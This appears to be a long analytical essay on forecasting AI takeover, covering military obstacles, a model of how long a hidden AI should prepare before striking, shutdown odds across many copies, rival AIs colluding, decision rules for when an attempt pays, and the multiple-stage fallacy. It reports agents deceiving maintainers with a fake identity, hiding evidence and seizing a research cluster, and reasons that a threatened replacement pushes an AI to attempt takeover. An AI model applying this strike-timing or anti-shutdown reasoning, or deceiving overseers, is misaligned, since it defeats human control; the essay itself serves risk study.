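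Overthrowing a government looks hardest, because governments have armies. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) sees three ways an AI might deal with armies: take over their weapons, build weapons of its own, or convince them not to fight. Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. Agents with total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none of it, because people guard and operate the equipment and most of it is offline. Even the "AI-enabled" drones in use today need people to launch them.

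Steckler also doubts that armed forces will hand their weapons over to AI quickly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. This slow adoption is good evidence against a military takeover in the next year or two, but weaker evidence against the third approach, which leaves the helicopters under human control. Troops can respond within hours, but only if somebody with authority orders them to and they know whom to fight.

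*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a Forethought essay about humans who might use AI to seize power, gives another reason to think governments could be a serious obstacle. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys whoever controls it. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes led only by the head of an AI company contribute about 8 percentage points, mainly because a government can notice such a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These are largely gut estimates about humans, but they suggest that an AI would also do better to work through a government than against one.

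### Secrecy and speed

An AI that prepares in secret takes longer to act but can surprise its opponents. Preparation improves its position, but each extra day is another chance for somebody to discover it.

A small model shows how these pressures interact. Suppose that discovery always ends the attempt and happens at a constant rate *h* per day, so the chance of staying hidden for *t* days is e^(−*ht*). Suppose also that after *t* days of preparation the AI has a chance of 1 − e^(−*gt*) of winning once it acts openly, where *g* measures how fast preparation helps. Its overall chance of success is

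*s*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × (1 − e^(−*gt*))

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to strike:

*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *g*/*h*)

With *g* at 0.01, purely as an illustration, the results are:

| Risk of discovery per day | Best time to strike | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | after 240 days | 72% |
| 1% | after 69 days | 25% |
| 10% | after 10 days | 4% |

If the AI in the top row struck after seven days instead, its chance of success would be about 7%. The visible part of its attempt might last an afternoon in either case, so a takeover after eight months of preparation could look instant to the public.

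The table also implies that better detection makes successful takeovers rarer, but those that do succeed may come sooner because the AI has a reason to hurry. Competition has a similar effect, since *h* can include the daily risk that a rival overtakes the AI or that its developer replaces it.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that discovery ends the attempt. People might discover an AI only after it had passed the point of no return. Weaker systems could provide earlier warnings, but there may not be much time to act on them. Gibbs reports that Christiano described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as saying it is an urgent priority to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away.

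Governments could prepare to notice more warning signs. In *Infinite Potential*, written after the research organisation RAND ran several exercises about the arrival of AGI, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) list capabilities that would help, including early-warning systems for biological threats and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. These would lengthen the warning time only if officials believed the warnings.

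### Whether people could shut it down

People could switch off a hostile AI only if enough of them agreed that it was hostile. Christiano expects the AI to interfere with that decision. He said in the lecture Gibbs reports that an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government took dramatic action to regain control, ordinary people might not know whether AI had caused the problem or the government or a technology company was abusing it. Some people would then resist the shutdown because they sincerely believed they were defending democracy against a coup.

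Competition makes agreement harder even without deception. Christiano describes companies that keep going because "if I don't do this, someone else will". He thinks one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad situation is that the United States concludes further development is unsafe after an adversary has obtained the technology. Weak security makes this more likely. In the interview with Patel, he said that if a developer built very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, the system or the techniques for building it had a good chance of being leaked or stolen.

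Christiano proposes slowing down now, by not training bigger and smarter models, until developers and governments are able to slow down later. He fears that "our brakes are not good enough" already. An international agreement would help, but rivalry between the United States and China is an obstacle. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who disagree about how soon superintelligence will come, both think people should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary.

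Even if people agreed to shut the AI down, they might fail to do it. If copies run at *n* sites and people switch off each site with probability *q*, independently of the others, they switch off every copy with probability *q*ⁿ. If *q* is 99.9%, the chance of switching off every copy is about 37% for 1,000 sites and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The true chance would probably be lower, since the AI would try to hide some of its copies.

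A partial shutdown could still help. Switching off 99% of the chips able to run the AI would cut 300 million copies to about 3 million. That might be too few to hold on to power, although a vastly superhuman system could remain dangerous and might rebuild. People would also have to keep the chips off for as long as any copy survived, and do without the work those chips had been doing. The more work they had handed over to AI, the harder this would be.

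### Which side rival AIs would take

A rival AI can affect the outcome only if it is capable enough, which depends on how AI improves. Buterin explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if every AI's power grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader and its rivals stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio increases. The worst case is a sudden leap, where whoever makes the decisive discovery first can use it to make further discoveries before anyone else does.

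For example, suppose a rival is three months behind. If power doubles every six months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as powerful (2^0.5). Suppose instead that the leader's power is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), which rises ever more steeply as the date *t* approaches *T*, and that the rival follows the same path three months later. The leader is then 1.25 times as powerful a year before *T*, 4 times as powerful a month before, and about 14 times as powerful a week before. No real system could follow that curve all the way to *T*, but the example shows that a three-month lead can give a small or an overwhelming advantage, depending on how power grows.

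In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's July 2025 criticism of AI 2027 with comments, and readers argued about how large a lead one AI could safely have over its rivals. Kokotajlo thought six months would probably be enough for a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals are not those people intended) to defeat an aligned rival. He would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of the frontier, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that if physical infrastructure takes years to build, a rival six months behind has time to catch up. His argument is persuasive if the takeover depends on robot factories, but it has little force if the takeover takes a week, because then only a rival that already exists could intervene.

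A capable rival AI might still not help humans resist. Lukas Finnveden, who also took part in the discussion, argued that if several superintelligences existed and all were misaligned, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Companies train their models with similar methods and data, so the same fault could appear in all of them.

Davidson asked why the AI systems would make a deal with one another and not with a group of humans. A single informer could expose the rest. People can also offer a reward through courts and contracts they intend to keep using, whereas an AI that is lying and breaking the law to seize power gives its partners good reason to doubt its promises. Revolutionaries often turn on each other for similar reasons. The reward need not be enormous if the AI values each extra unit of resources less than the one before.

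Finnveden agreed that people should try to offer such deals but doubted that the deals would reliably prevent a takeover. People might not make a credible offer in time, and once AIs became capable enough, people could no longer judge which AI was telling the truth about the others. Thane Ruthenis went further, arguing that humans could neither verify nor enforce a deal with a superintelligence, and that it would betray them once they stopped being useful.

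The argument for informers is stronger when the AI systems are only somewhat superhuman and one of them can produce evidence that people understand, such as records of an attempted escape. Finnveden's worry seems more serious with vastly superhuman systems. A rival might also stay out because it expects to do well whoever wins, or because its owners have not given it access to anything useful. An estimator should therefore divide the probability among a rival defending humans, staying out and joining the takeover.

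### Buterin's case for defence

In his essay, Buterin accepts AI 2027's account of how AI develops, for the sake of argument, but disputes its ending. He thinks the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while leaving everyone else's ability to defend themselves roughly unchanged. Yet AI 2027 also expects medicine to have cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. If one AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-best AI can install sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

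Buterin applies this to the biological attack that ends the scenario. Cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, quick warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and modest improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A disease that each patient would otherwise pass to 15 others would then reach fewer than one on average, and would die out. Buterin accepts that a biological war would still be extremely dangerous, but defences that made an attack likely to fail at least partly might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

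In computer security, he expects defenders to gain the advantage eventually, because developers could use the same AI to find and fix flaws before releasing their software. To counter persuasion, he proposes giving people, or at least the officials who make the main decisions, an AI that is loyal to them and only slightly less capable than the one trying to persuade them.

Buterin says his argument holds only if the leading AI does not control every local security force, cannot disable everyone's defences at once, and does not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves.

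The best reply is that these conditions would probably no longer hold. Kokotajlo argues that in AI 2027 the leading companies' AI systems would be developing nearly all the new technology, and would have bought, joined or outcompeted everyone else. No trustworthy second-best AI would be left to make the filters or advise the officials. The misaligned systems could pay for many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop them. Stopping one kind of attack would also not be enough to win a war. Even if France's power grid were immune to hacking, France would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

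Davidson suggested that a company could catch an AI withholding good ideas by asking it for the 50 most promising defences and asking human experts for their own list. If the AI had left out a good idea that the humans found, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo answered that people would disagree about what an omission meant, just as the public cannot agree whether a company that neglects a sensible reform has bad intentions. Finnveden thought that pressure from a company's whole staff would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo accepted this, but expected the leadership to trust the AI.

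Buterin has shown that the sudden, clean extinction in AI 2027 is less well supported than it appears, and Kokotajlo concedes that reality would probably be messier. On loss of control, Kokotajlo's argument is stronger as long as one group of misaligned systems is far ahead and people trust it, but Buterin's is stronger if a trustworthy rival is close behind.

Buterin says his argument gets stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive, and Kokotajlo agrees. Defences help against a takeover within a week only if people have already installed them, which they often fail to do. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before such cases appeared.

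### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) examined whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They analysed how an AI might exploit three familiar dangers.

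- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. People are too numerous and too widely scattered.
- Engineered diseases were a plausible threat. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would spare more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. The AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
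- Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, but the AI would have to get industry to produce them in huge quantities without international monitors stopping it.

The team concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction. The AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating without humans.

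This finding limits how probable extinction can be, at least by these methods, but it has little bearing on loss of control, because an AI can rule people without killing them all, as human conquerors have. In May 1940, most Dutch forces surrendered within a day of the German bombing of Rotterdam, which killed roughly 1,000 people in a country of about nine million. The bombing was not the only cause, since the army was already losing and other cities were under threat, but more than 99.9% of the population was still alive when Germany took control of the country.

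Two of RAND's requirements also do not apply if the AI's aim is control. The AI does not need to want everyone dead, and it can keep people working in its power stations. The RAND study therefore does not justify setting *s* near zero, because it assessed extinction rather than control. The study does not set a firm limit on the risk of extinction either, since an AI that already had control could take centuries to cause it or use a method the team did not consider.

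### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. The earlier estimate of *s*, about 0.48, will serve as the case with no capable rival and no warning.

Now suppose that people get a month's warning before the point of no return. If there is a 40% chance that governments respond effectively, and an effective response cuts *s* to 0.10, then

*s* = 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33

A capable rival could change these figures in either direction:

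| Situation | *s* with no warning | *s* with a month's warning |
|---|---|---|
| No capable rival | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Rival defends humans | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Rival stays out | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Rival joins the takeover | 0.65 | 0.55 |

If the estimator gives the rival a 30% chance of defending humans, a 40% chance of staying out and a 30% chance of joining the takeover, *s* averages 0.45 without warning and 0.31 with it. The rival then makes almost no difference, because its possible help and betrayal nearly cancel out. If the chances are instead 60%, 30% and 10%, *s* falls to 0.33 without warning and 0.18 with it. Two people who agree about everything else in the table could therefore differ widely on *s* if one agrees with Davidson about informers and the other agrees with Finnveden about collusion.

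For a takeover within seven days of the AI's arrival, a month's warning would have to come before the AI arrived, for instance if people caught an earlier system preparing a takeover. Without such a warning, the left-hand column applies, but 0.48 may be too high because the AI would also have had only a week to prepare.

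## Adding the chance that the AI would try

Every value of *s* so far assumes that a superintelligence attempts a takeover. A forecast also needs *a*, the chance that it makes an attempt. Nobody can measure *a* directly, but simple decision theory shows what it depends on, including *s*.

### When an attempt pays

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and continued cooperation with people at *c*. If it thinks an attempt would succeed with probability *p*, the expected value of trying is

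*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

so a single attempt pays only when *p* is greater than *c*. An AI with *c* = 0.9 already gets most of what it wants by cooperating, and should try only if it is more than 90% sure of success. With *c* = 0.2, any chance above 20% is enough. Given an even chance of success, the AI with *c* = 0.2 would try and the one with *c* = 0.9 would not. If *c* is above 1, the AI prefers cooperation even to certain success, so it never tries.

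This assumes that people discover every failed attempt. If half of all failures went unnoticed and the AI could carry on cooperating afterwards, a failed attempt would be worth *c*/2 on average. The threshold would then be *c*/(2 − *c*), which lowers it from 90% to 82% for the first value of *c* and from 20% to 11% for the second.

The rule also uses the AI's own estimate of its chances, which may differ from the forecaster's *s*. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July because they wrongly believed that a check existed, so an AI might well attempt a takeover that a better-informed one would avoid.

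### Why an easy takeover needs little ambition

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, sets out what goes into this decision. (Carlsmith had earlier estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by multiplying six steps.) Besides the probability of success, the AI's choice depends on the value *B* of its best peaceful option, the value *T* of the world after a takeover, its inhibitions *I* about what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing, and the value *F* of a failed attempt. Rescaling these to the scale above gives

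*c* = (*B* − *F*) / (*T* − *I* − *F*)

With *B* at 50, *T* at 100, and *I* and *F* at 0, *c* is 0.5. If the AI dreads failure, so that *F* is −100, *c* rises to 0.75. If inhibitions also reduce the value of success by 30, *c* rises to 0.88. If they reduce it by 50 or more, no probability of success makes an attempt worthwhile.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover, such as those of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, depend heavily on assuming that takeover would be very easy and that many different routes would work. In Bostrom's example, an AI with the task of making at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has done so. If the AI is already 99.5% sure that the paperclip exists, a takeover can add only half a percentage point. That gain is enough to justify a takeover that is certain to succeed, but if there is a 1% chance that the attempt fails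 and people destroy the paperclip, the AI should not try.

An AI's inhibitions are more likely to stop it from trying to take over if it has few ways to succeed. If it has thousands, it can probably find one that its training against deception or violence does not quite cover. If only a few would work, and all of them require hacking data centres or lying to people, fairly crude training might be enough to rule them out.

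The faster a takeover could be, the more kinds of AI would have some reason to attempt one, including systems with very short-term goals. For example, an AI that cares only about fetching coffee in the next five minutes has no use for a takeover that takes a year.

The researcher Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, objects that even an easy takeover might not be worth it. An AI whose goals are nothing like ours could sell its labour, grow rich and legally buy what it wanted, without fighting a war or risking shutdown. Barnett therefore expects *c* to stay high as *p* rises. Another commenter expects almost no overlap between such an AI's values and ours, and so puts the value of peaceful alternatives very close to zero. Barnett seems more convincing about an AI that is moderately ahead of people, which has something to gain from trade and much to fear from war. But once *p*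 is 0.99, *c* has to be at least 0.99 to prevent an attempt, so ordinary trade would have to give the AI nearly everything that ruling the world would. Barnett also concedes that the argument does not cover a lawful takeover in which people voluntarily hand over control.

### Waiting, rivals and replacement

An AI can also cooperate now and try later. Suppose that *c* is 0.2, that *p* is 0.6 today and that it will be 0.9 in a year. Let *k* be the chance that the AI still has its opportunity by then, and *r* the value to it of losing that opportunity, for instance because a rival has overtaken it or its developer has replaced it. Then

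value of waiting = *k* × 0.9 + (1 − *k*) × *r*

If *r* is 0, waiting is better than an immediate attempt only when *k* is above two-thirds. If *k* is 0.5, waiting is worth 0.45, so the AI should try now, even though its odds would be much better next year.

Losing the opportunity may still be worth something to the AI. If *r* is 0.5, waiting is worth 0.70 and the AI should hold back. People might raise *r* by promising to preserve retired systems or to give them some of what they want, if the AI believed the promise. An AI whose successor will share its goals also has little reason to hurry, as with Agent-4 in AI 2027, which secretly designed its own successor.

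An AI that would otherwise cooperate may attempt a takeover if it expects to be replaced. An AI with *c* = 0.9 would normally ignore a 10% chance of success. If it learns that its developer will retrain it tomorrow and remove its goals, cooperation might be worth only 0.05 to it, and the 10% chance becomes attractive. The threat of replacement makes an AI more likely to attempt a takeover in the first week after it arrives, but it also makes the attempt less likely to succeed.

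### Why averages can mislead

A better chance of success makes an attempt more attractive, so *a* and *s* tend to rise together. Multiplying an average *a* by an average *s* does not account for this.

The earlier illustration gave four equally likely cases, with success probabilities of 0.02, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.95, which average about 0.42. If the AI knows which case it is in and follows the decision rule, the results are:

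| Value of cooperation (*c*) | Cases in which it tries | *a* | *a* × average of all four cases | Actual chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30, 0.40 and 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 only | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

For the AI with *c* = 0.9, the simple product is less than half the true figure because it includes cases in which the AI would never have made an attempt. Since *s* is conditional on an attempt, it should be averaged only over the cases in which the AI tries. That average is 0.55 when *c* is 0.2 and 0.95 when *c* is 0.9, and multiplying it by *a* gives the right answer.

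The simple product can also be too high. This happens if the AI systems most likely to try are weak ones that expect to be replaced, because most attempts will then happen where *s* is low.

### What training might make an AI want

The value of *c* depends on the AI's goals. MIRI thinks a superintelligence built with anything like present methods is very likely to pursue the wrong ones. Part of its argument is that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us, and that most states of the world it might try to bring about would be incompatible with human life. If so, not knowing the AI's goals is no reason to think a good outcome is as likely as a bad one. An AI with goals that are bad for us would probably have a low *c*, because people would not willingly let it pursue them.

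Carlsmith repeats a reply he first heard from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts do not make a working car, but carmakers do not arrange parts at random. Developers do not pick an AI's goals at random either, so the key question is how precisely training can select them, which Carlsmith considers an open empirical matter.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) worries about what training currently selects for. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. If deceiving the grader earns a higher score than doing the work, training strengthens deception. An agent might come to care about reward, or about something that usually goes with it, and then seek power and hide what it is doing because this helps it get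 what it cares about.

At the Hinton Lectures, Christiano cited the AISI test in which a model tried to get a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, reports that the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, hid evidence of its actions and created a second identity, posing as a user, to make the request look reasonable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appears to examine the same incident. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

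That is good evidence that a capable agent will sometimes deceive people to finish a task. It is weaker evidence of a desire for power, since the agent was apparently trying only to complete its challenge. But an agent that aims only for a high score could still have a low *c* if people regularly kept it from getting one. Christiano is not confident that developers will solve the problem in time. According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

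Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, takes the opposite view. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, which shaped animals to survive and compete. AI systems did not evolve that way, so they would have no such drive unless somebody built it in. This is a sensible warning against imagining AI as an ambitious human, but it does not answer the worry that an AI could seek control as a means to some other goal. OpenAI's agents took over a research cluster while looking for a way to pass a test, although nobody had trained them to seek out servers.

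Researchers also disagree about how often control would be useful enough for an AI to seek it. The claim that many different goals give an agent a reason to seek power is called instrumental convergence, and some researchers have tried to prove versions of it mathematically. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines two such attempts, including one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and MIRI's Nate Soares, and concludes that they do not establish what the argument for takeover needs. If he is right, the case for a high *a* depends more on how real systems behave than on theorems.

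An estimator can turn these views into a value of *a* by spreading probability over values of *c*. The figures here are invented and use the same four cases as before. Someone persuaded by MIRI might put 90% on *c* = 0.2 and 10% on a *c* above 1, which makes *a* about 0.68. A reader who sides with LeCun might put 95% on a *c* above 1 and 5% on 0.9, which makes *a* about 0.01. With 50% on a *c* above 1, 30% on 0.9 and 20% on 0.2, *a* is about 0.23. Disagreement about motive can therefore change a forecast even more than the disagreements about *s* did.

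### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An AI system with harmful goals can still be safe if its abilities are limited. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The rating was up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic first argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. It also thought its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that no one knew about. If a model did have it, however, Anthropic considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

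Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

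The agreement is reassuring only about July. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities, although it thought the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

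Growing ability weakens the argument because it raises *s*, and once *s* passes *c*, the AI also has a reason to try. For an AI with *c* = 0.2, an increase in *s* from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the chance of takeover from 0 to 0.3, even if the AI's goals stay the same. Tests of a model's goals and monitoring of its work also become less reliable as the model gets better at hiding things. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and lists this as a limitation of its assessment.

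Good behaviour by a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a strong one will behave. When *s* is 0.05, an AI with *c* = 0.2 and an AI with no wish to take over should both cooperate. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's *The Problem* compared this to raising a dragon, where lessons learned while it is young and harmless must work on the first try once it can burn down the city, however slowly it grows. Another replied that different circumstances do not by themselves make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. But the same person agreed that it would be foolish to assume that AI systems will not act against people once they have the means, just because they did not act against them before.

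Testers could stage a fake opportunity to seize power, but models can recognise tests, as Christiano warned. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher writes that people are losing the ability to see how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control, and that models may score well on alignment tests only because training taught them to game the tests. An estimator can reasonably use METR's finding to set a low *s* for the models of July 2026, but should infer very little from it about *a* for a superintelligence.

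## Multiplying the steps together without common errors

To get from *a* and *s* to an overall probability of takeover, a forecaster also needs the chance that somebody builds a capable enough system and deploys it. Forecasters usually split the path to takeover into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. Some people who work on AI risk distrust this method because it can make almost anything look unlikely.

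### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces what humanity could achieve in the long run. These systems make plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, but they need not be superintelligent.

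| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
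| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith puts incentives at 80% and not higher because collections of specialised programs might do the work without any single system that plans and understands power. The estimate for difficulty is 40% because Carlsmith hopes that training hard against visible power-seeking would help a lot, and that testing would expose many unsafe systems before anyone used them. On damage, Carlsmith expects early warnings and strong motives to avoid disasters, but also a number of careless developers and little international coordination.

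Premise 5 covers takeover, so multiplying only the first five probabilities gives Carlsmith's implied probability of takeover by 2070, which is 5.4%. Dividing that by his 65% probability that such systems will be feasible by then gives about 8%, the probability of takeover if they can be built by then.

The 40% for premise 5 resembles *s*, but it applies only after misbehaving AI has already done more than a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thinks the situation would look dire at that point, though the world might still respond well enough to prevent disempowerment. An AI that stayed hidden until it was nearly certain to win would leave no time for that. Disempowerment would follow the damage almost immediately, so 40% would be too low for the step between them. The estimate therefore fits a slow, messy struggle better than a sudden takeover.

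None of the six premises concerns speed. If one in ten successful takeovers happened within a week, as in the earlier illustration, the 5.4% estimate would imply about a 0.5% chance of a takeover that fast.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% without attaching new numbers to the premises. To reach 10% by changing premise 5 alone, he would have had to raise it to about 78%. Raising premises 3, 4 and 5 by a quarter each, to 50%, 81% and 50%, also roughly doubles the product. Several small changes in the same direction can have a large effect on the total.

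Carlsmith never claimed much precision. The product was about 40% with pessimistic inputs and about 1% with optimistic ones. Even the central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations seemed most important that day. Carlsmith also thought the product was slightly too low, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and would have added a percentage point or two.

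### How extra steps shrink the answer

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and 0.5^6 is about 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets had Trump at 75%, and he went on to win the nomination.

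Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference site entry that quotes him at length, Silver may have been right to think in advance that Trump would probably lose, but was more likely wrong about the later stages. If Trump had already passed four stages, that would be evidence that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, so his chances of passing the fifth should have been well above 50%.

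Arbital describes several common errors. People may multiply unconditional probabilities when each later probability should assume that the earlier steps have happened. Even those who know this tend to adjust too little, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience it. They may also treat a step as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. For example, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that he didn't need a sixth. People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the final probability falls as more steps are listed. Yudkowsky concluded that multiplying stages is "a doomed methodology" and advised against using it at all.

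Soares applied this criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Soares argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, their answer will drift towards 1 in 2^*n*, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that the number of steps had largely determined it.

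Carlsmith had also written a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. Soares put the same three premises at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-premise version, Soares's quick estimates came to 69%.

| | Three premises | Six premises |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Soares | 77% | 69% |

Going from three premises to six lowered Soares's estimate by 8 percentage points and did not change Carlsmith's, while their estimates differed by more than 60 points in both versions. Most of their disagreement must therefore be about AI rather than the number of premises. Soares expected less time to prepare, less competent institutions and a much smaller gap between an AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage and one that can kill everyone. The comparison does not completely rule out that using six premises biased Carlsmith's estimate,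 because he had grown used to the six-premise numbers and tried to keep the two versions consistent.

Other people have defended the method. Yudkowsky had cited the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) as an "egregious" example. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional. He also pointed out that businesses often estimate how many visitors to a website will become customers by multiplying the rates for each stage, and that this works much better than guessing the total. But those businesses have measured their rates on thousands of visitors, while nobody has measured any of Carlsmith's probabilities.

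A commenter on *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, an essay in the form of a dialogue, added that the underlying equation is simply true. For any four events,

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

Any error must come from the numbers or the choice of steps. Carlsmith made a similar point to Soares, using the prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Multiplying correctly gives this prediction a low probability because it requires several unlikely events. Yudkowsky's warning is a good reason to check each conditional probability, but abandoning multiplication would only hide the steps inside a single guess.

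### When the steps share a cause

Suppose a takeover requires five steps, and the forecaster cannot tell which of two equally likely worlds we live in. In world A, AI systems are hard to align and institutions react slowly, so each step has a 95% chance of succeeding. Each step has only a 40% chance in world B, where alignment is easier and institutions react faster. Within either world, the steps are independent.

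In world A, all five steps happen with probability 0.95^5, or about 77%. In world B, the probability is 0.40^5, or about 1%. The true chance of takeover is the average of these, 39%.

A forecaster who averages first gets a very different answer. Each step has an average probability of 67.5%, and 0.675^5 is only 14%. All five averages are correct, but multiplying them treats the steps as independent when they are not. If the first step happens, we are more likely to be in world A, so the second becomes more likely too.

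| Step | Average probability | Probability given all earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| First | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Second | 67.5% | 78.7% |
| Third | 67.5% | 86.7% |
| Fourth | 67.5% | 91.2% |
| Fifth | 67.5% | 93.3% |

The numbers in the right-hand column multiply to 39%. The last two might look overconfident to someone who had not seen the reasoning. Arbital makes the same point about Trump, whose 75% chance in the prediction markets implied about an 80% chance of collecting enough delegates and then a 90% chance at the convention.

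Carlsmith and Soares discussed what might correspond to worlds A and B in a real forecast. Carlsmith suggested a very fast takeoff, general incompetence in society, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most of these questions. Timing could also matter, since Soares would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI arrived after 2070. Raising the probability of Carlsmith's first premise from 65% to 100%, because such systems now seem certain to arrive well before 2070, would raise the product only from 5.1% to 7.9%. But people would also have had less time to learn how to make the systems safe, so the probabilities of the later premises should probably rise too.

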